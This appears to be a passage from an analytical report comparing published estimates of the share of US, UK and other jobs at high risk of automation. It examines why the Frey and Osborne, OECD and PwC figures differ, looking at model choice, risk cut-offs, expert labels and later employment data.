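According to the 2021 report, PwC had already switched to a random forest for the February 2018 study, training it on Frey and Osborne's hand labels instead of their scores. The US share stayed at 38% and the UK share at 30%. This suggests the choice of classifier made little difference, although the same hand labels set the overall level of both models' estimates.

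The new estimates put 7% of UK jobs at high risk within five years, 18% within ten and 28% within twenty. The last figure is close to the earlier 30% but measures something different. For each period, the experts judged whether employers would adopt the technology widely enough to make most of an occupation's workers unnecessary, so they had already allowed for some of the barriers that Hawksworth listed as caveats in 2017.

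For the same reason, PwC stopped reducing the result by a third and instead treated the whole 28% as jobs that AI could displace. So its central estimate of UK jobs displaced over 20 years rose from about 7 million in 2018 to about 9 million in 2021, even though the high-risk share had fallen slightly.

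## Why the shares differ and which explanations hold up

Frey and Osborne were the only one of the three teams to give everyone in an occupation the same score. PwC and Arntz's team both scored individual workers from the same survey, yet their US shares are 29 percentage points apart.

| Study | Unit scored | Data on work | Model | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupation | O*NET ratings of 702 occupations | Gaussian process classifier trained on the 70 hand labels | 47% | 35% |
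| Arntz and colleagues | Worker | PIAAC, matched to Frey and Osborne's scores | Fractional logit within an EM algorithm | 9% | 10% |
| PwC | Worker | PIAAC, matched to Frey and Osborne's scores | EM algorithm for the weights, then a separate, recalibrated classifier | 38% | 30% |

PwC's US share is 9 points below Frey and Osborne's and 29 points above that of Arntz and colleagues. For the UK, it is 5 points below and 20 points above. PwC also used data on workers' tasks, so that data alone can't explain why Arntz and colleagues' shares are about 10%.

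### Nine points that may have nothing to do with tasks

PwC took its lower figure as some support for the view that differences in tasks within occupations reduce the risk. The OECD team's 2017 follow-up suggests another source for the nine-point gap between PwC's figure and Frey and Osborne's. Arntz and colleagues started from an occupation-based share of 38%, not Frey and Osborne's 47%, and described the drop from 38% to 9% as the effect of tasks with all else equal.

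"All else equal" implies that both figures describe the same workers. If so, the share had already fallen from 47% to 38% before the calculation included tasks. The drop probably came from switching from official employment counts to a sample survey and from matching American occupations to other codes.

PwC's own share is also 38%. The match could be a coincidence, especially as PwC recalibrated its scores, but PwC's model still put as many Americans at high risk as a method that ignores differences between workers in the same occupation. PwC's 38% is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that tasks lower the risk "somewhat".

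That leaves the 29 points between 38% and 9%. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) suggested in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* that the gap arises because workers specialise in different "non-automatable niches" within their occupations, which a description of the typical worker misses. They also thought people might be moving towards tasks that complement new technology. Their essay, published a year after PwC's article, did not address PwC's charge that the 9% came from the method.

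### Lower risk or flatter predictions?

In an invented example, a small gain in a model's accuracy changes the high-risk share abruptly. Suppose half of all workers have a true score of 0.95 and the other half 0.10, so the correct high-risk share is 50%. A model sorts the workers into two equal groups and gets 70% of them right. Its best prediction for the upper group is the average score of the people in it:

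0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

If the model gets 70% of workers right, it predicts a risk of 0.695 for the higher group and 0.355 for the lower group. Nobody reaches 0.70, so the high-risk share is zero. If it gets 90% right, the predictions are 0.865 and 0.185, and half of all workers are at high risk. The share jumps from zero to half at an accuracy of about 70.6%, so an increase from 70% to 71% is enough to cause the change.

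The average prediction is 0.525 in every case, the same as the average true score. The fractional logit that Arntz and colleagues used included a constant term, so its average prediction also equals the weighted average of the scores it was fitted to. The regression therefore cannot show that workers as a whole do less automatable work than their job titles suggest. If it lowers the score of a bookkeeper who spends the day with clients, it has to raise someone else's. But the niche explanation implies that the average should fall.

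The average seems to have fallen between the two studies, but the regression cannot be the reason. In Frey and Osborne's results, 47% of US jobs scored above 0.7 and another 19% scored at least 0.3, so the average must have been at least 0.39. Many of the high-risk occupations scored above 0.9, so the real average was well above that minimum. Arntz and colleagues reported a US average of 0.38. The difference must come from the sample, the matching of occupation codes or the weights on each worker's possible scores.

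When PwC reran the OECD model with better predictors, the high-risk share rose, as in the invented example. This is good evidence that the 9% depends on which questions the model includes, and a share that changes with the choice of predictors is not a reliable measure of how many jobs machines could do.

The higher share is not necessarily the right one, because the model is fitted to scores for whole occupations. If two bookkeepers both have a target score of 0.98 and the model gives 0.60 to the one who spends the day advising clients, the difference of 0.38 counts as an error in the fit statistics, even if 0.60 describes that job better. A model with a perfect fit would give both bookkeepers 0.98. It would reproduce the occupation-based share and miss the differences between workers that the task-based approach was meant to find.

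This objection is based on the model's design rather than on a test. Testing it would require experts to judge a sample of individual jobs, including several with the same title. The 70 hand labels cannot be used for this because each applies to a whole occupation.

### An independent test in Austria

*The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) came closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the task data. Fabian Stephany, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Hanno Lorenz, of the Austrian think tank Agenda Austria, collected new labels instead of reusing the 2013 ones. Between December 2017 and January 2018 they surveyed 35 people, of whom 21 worked on machine learning or AI and 14 represented companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail.

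The respondents considered the 100 most common occupations in Austria. For each one, they said whether machines would take over its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. Stephany and Lorenz then fitted two kinds of model to PIAAC data, using the same types of information about workers and their tasks:

- **A binary model**, an ordinary logit, predicted a yes or a no. It used only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of respondents agreed.
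- **A fractional model** predicted the proportion of respondents who had said yes, so it could also use the occupations that divided them.

The binary model produced many very high and very low probabilities, so its high-risk group was large. The fractional model produced a bell-shaped distribution with few workers at high risk. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two. Stephany and Lorenz concluded that earlier studies disagreed much more because of their choice of model than because of tasks or personal characteristics.

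Their result supports PwC's suspicion about the 9%, and it makes the 47% look fragile too, since Frey and Osborne also used a binary model. But Stephany and Lorenz's binary model also left out the occupations that divided the experts. This removes many of the middling cases, which would push predictions towards the extremes under almost any method. When they relaxed the 75% rule, the binary results moved slightly towards the fractional ones. Frey and Osborne had likewise labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

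A fractional model does not always produce a bell shape either. PwC used one in its rerun, and the distribution moved towards two peaks as the predictors improved. The high-risk share depends on the type of model, the strength of its predictors and the cases used to train it. No published comparison of the three estimates varies these factors one at a time.

### Finer occupation codes

The broad two-digit occupation codes in the American data could also have flattened the OECD team's predictions, before tasks played any part.

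The economists Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini reduced this problem in another OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training* (2018). They used Canadian PIAAC data, which has four-digit occupation codes, to find workers in the occupations that Frey and Osborne's group had judged. They then related those judgements to survey questions resembling the 2013 bottlenecks and applied the results to workers in other countries (Quintini 2019).

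They found 14% of jobs at high risk across 32 countries. The World Economic Forum's *Here are the countries safest from a robot job revolution* (2018) gives their US share as about 10%. Tech Monitor reported that a later OECD study, the 2019 *Employment Outlook*, put the UK's risk below the OECD average, which would mean a share under 14% if that study used the same estimates.

The table compares their results with two other sets of estimates based on PIAAC.

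| | Arntz and colleagues (2016) | Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) | PwC (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 9% | 10% | 38% |
| Finland | 7% | 7% | 22% |
| Slovakia | 11% | 33% | 44% |
| Average | 9% (21 countries) | 14% (32 countries) | 30% (29 countries) |

If the broad codes were the main reason for the low US share, finer codes should have raised it by much more than a point. The small increase is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because Nedelkoska and Quintini also changed the predictors and trained their model on Canadians. Either change could have offset the effect of finer codes. PwC's rerun suggests that a narrower set of predictors would tend to lower the share.

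The 10% figure is also a problem for Stephany and Lorenz, because it shows that yes-or-no judgements do not always produce a large high-risk group. Nedelkoska and Quintini started from such judgements, as Frey and Osborne did, and still found a small group.

Other countries' shares changed much more than the US share. Slovakia's tripled, while Norway's fell from 10% to about 6%, from just above the US share to well below it. So the method affects which countries look most exposed as well as the overall level.

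Nedelkoska and Quintini's results give some support to the premise of the task-based approach. When Quintini broke down the differences in average risk between Canada and other countries, about half came from people in the same occupations doing different tasks, and the other half from differences in the mix of occupations. Tasks evidently vary within an occupation, though it is unclear how much this lowers the number of jobs above a risk cut-off.

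The cut-off has a large effect even when the predictions stay the same. According to the OECD's *Ensuring good jobs for all*, another 32% of jobs across the 32 countries had a probability between 50% and 70%. In the US, nearly 40% of jobs had a probability above 50%. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would therefore roughly quadruple Nedelkoska and Quintini's US share and bring it close to PwC's 38%.

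### Are the hand labels sound?

Errors in the shared hand labels would not explain the gaps between the three shares, but they could make all three wrong together.

Stephany and Lorenz objected that machine learning experts know the technology but may not know the settings where people would use it. For example, a bank's chatbot might work well, but some customers may still prefer to talk to a person. This is a fair objection to treating the labels as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the labels themselves, which concern only what machines could do.

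Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem. Stephany and Lorenz's respondents reached 75% agreement on fewer than half of the 100 occupations, although they were asked about a lower threshold than full automation. Frey and Osborne used their model to classify most such cases.

Later panels can disagree even about the occupations that Frey and Osborne did label. PwC's experts changed the label for waiters to automatable in 2019, but only 18% of the Austrian respondents thought machines would take over much of a waiter's work. The different time frames may explain some of the disagreement, since the Austrians looked ten years ahead and PwC's experts looked up to twenty. But PwC's panel agreed with most of the original labels, which suggests that they didn't just reflect the views of one group of researchers.

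The nine bottleneck variables also support the labels. Arntz and colleagues noted that Frey and Osborne defined these variables after the workshop, so the experts had not used them when judging occupations. The variables still predicted the labels well, which makes it less likely that the experts were answering at random. However, Frey and Osborne could still have favoured variables that suited labels they had already seen.

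The labels also affect which workers appear to be at risk. The Austrian respondents expected computer-based office routines to change most and physical work to change little, while Frey and Osborne put most production and transport jobs in the high-risk band. Stephany and Lorenz found that people with a medium level of schooling were the most exposed, whereas Quintini, using the 2013 judgements, found that risk fell steadily as education and pay rose. Both analyses used PIAAC, so much of the difference probably comes from the experts and the questions they were asked.

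### Employment since 2012

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates with employment in 38 groups of occupations across 21 countries. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Job tenure also fell more in the riskier occupations, after allowing for workers' ages. The OECD called the estimates "good predictors of subsequent employment growth".

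The risk estimates predicted employment growth less well for some individual occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, but their numbers grew faster than almost any other group's. Countries with a higher average risk also showed no sign of slower employment growth.

Rising education levels, as well as automation, may help explain the gap between 6% and 18%. In 2012, the riskier half of occupations employed 74% of workers with little education but only 13% of the highly educated, and the number of people with little education was falling anyway. Employers in the safer occupations had a growing supply of graduates to hire.

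Even if automation caused the whole gap, the gap would support only the ranking of occupations. It wouldn't help in choosing between 9% and 38%, because two models can rank occupations in the same order but put very different numbers of workers above 70% risk. The riskier half of occupations also gained jobs overall, which fits all three teams' warnings against reading the shares as job losses.

### What newer AI does to the 2013 bottlenecks

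Lassebie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, asked AI experts to rate how automatable about 100 skills and abilities were, instead of rating whole occupations. They found that machines could now replicate several high-level cognitive skills, but highly skilled occupations were still less at risk because they also needed abilities that machines lacked. Even in the highest-risk occupations, only 18% to 27% of the necessary skills and abilities were highly automatable. On those ratings, few occupations would meet Frey and Osborne's standard of full automation.

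These ratings predate the spread of generative AI. Of Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks to automation, creativity has probably weakened the most as a barrier since then, because current models can write, draw and compose music. The need for social intelligence is also less of a barrier in work done through written or spoken exchanges, such as routine negotiation, but it has weakened less where people want someone physically present. Handling objects in cluttered surroundings remains difficult for robots, although they are improving.

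The task-based scores have become outdated in a similar way. In the model of Arntz and colleagues, programming, article writing and professional reading lower a worker's score, but language models now do much of this work. The model would therefore probably score software developers and writers too low. Surveying more of them would not fix this, because the model was fitted to the 2013 judgements, which rated their occupations as safe.
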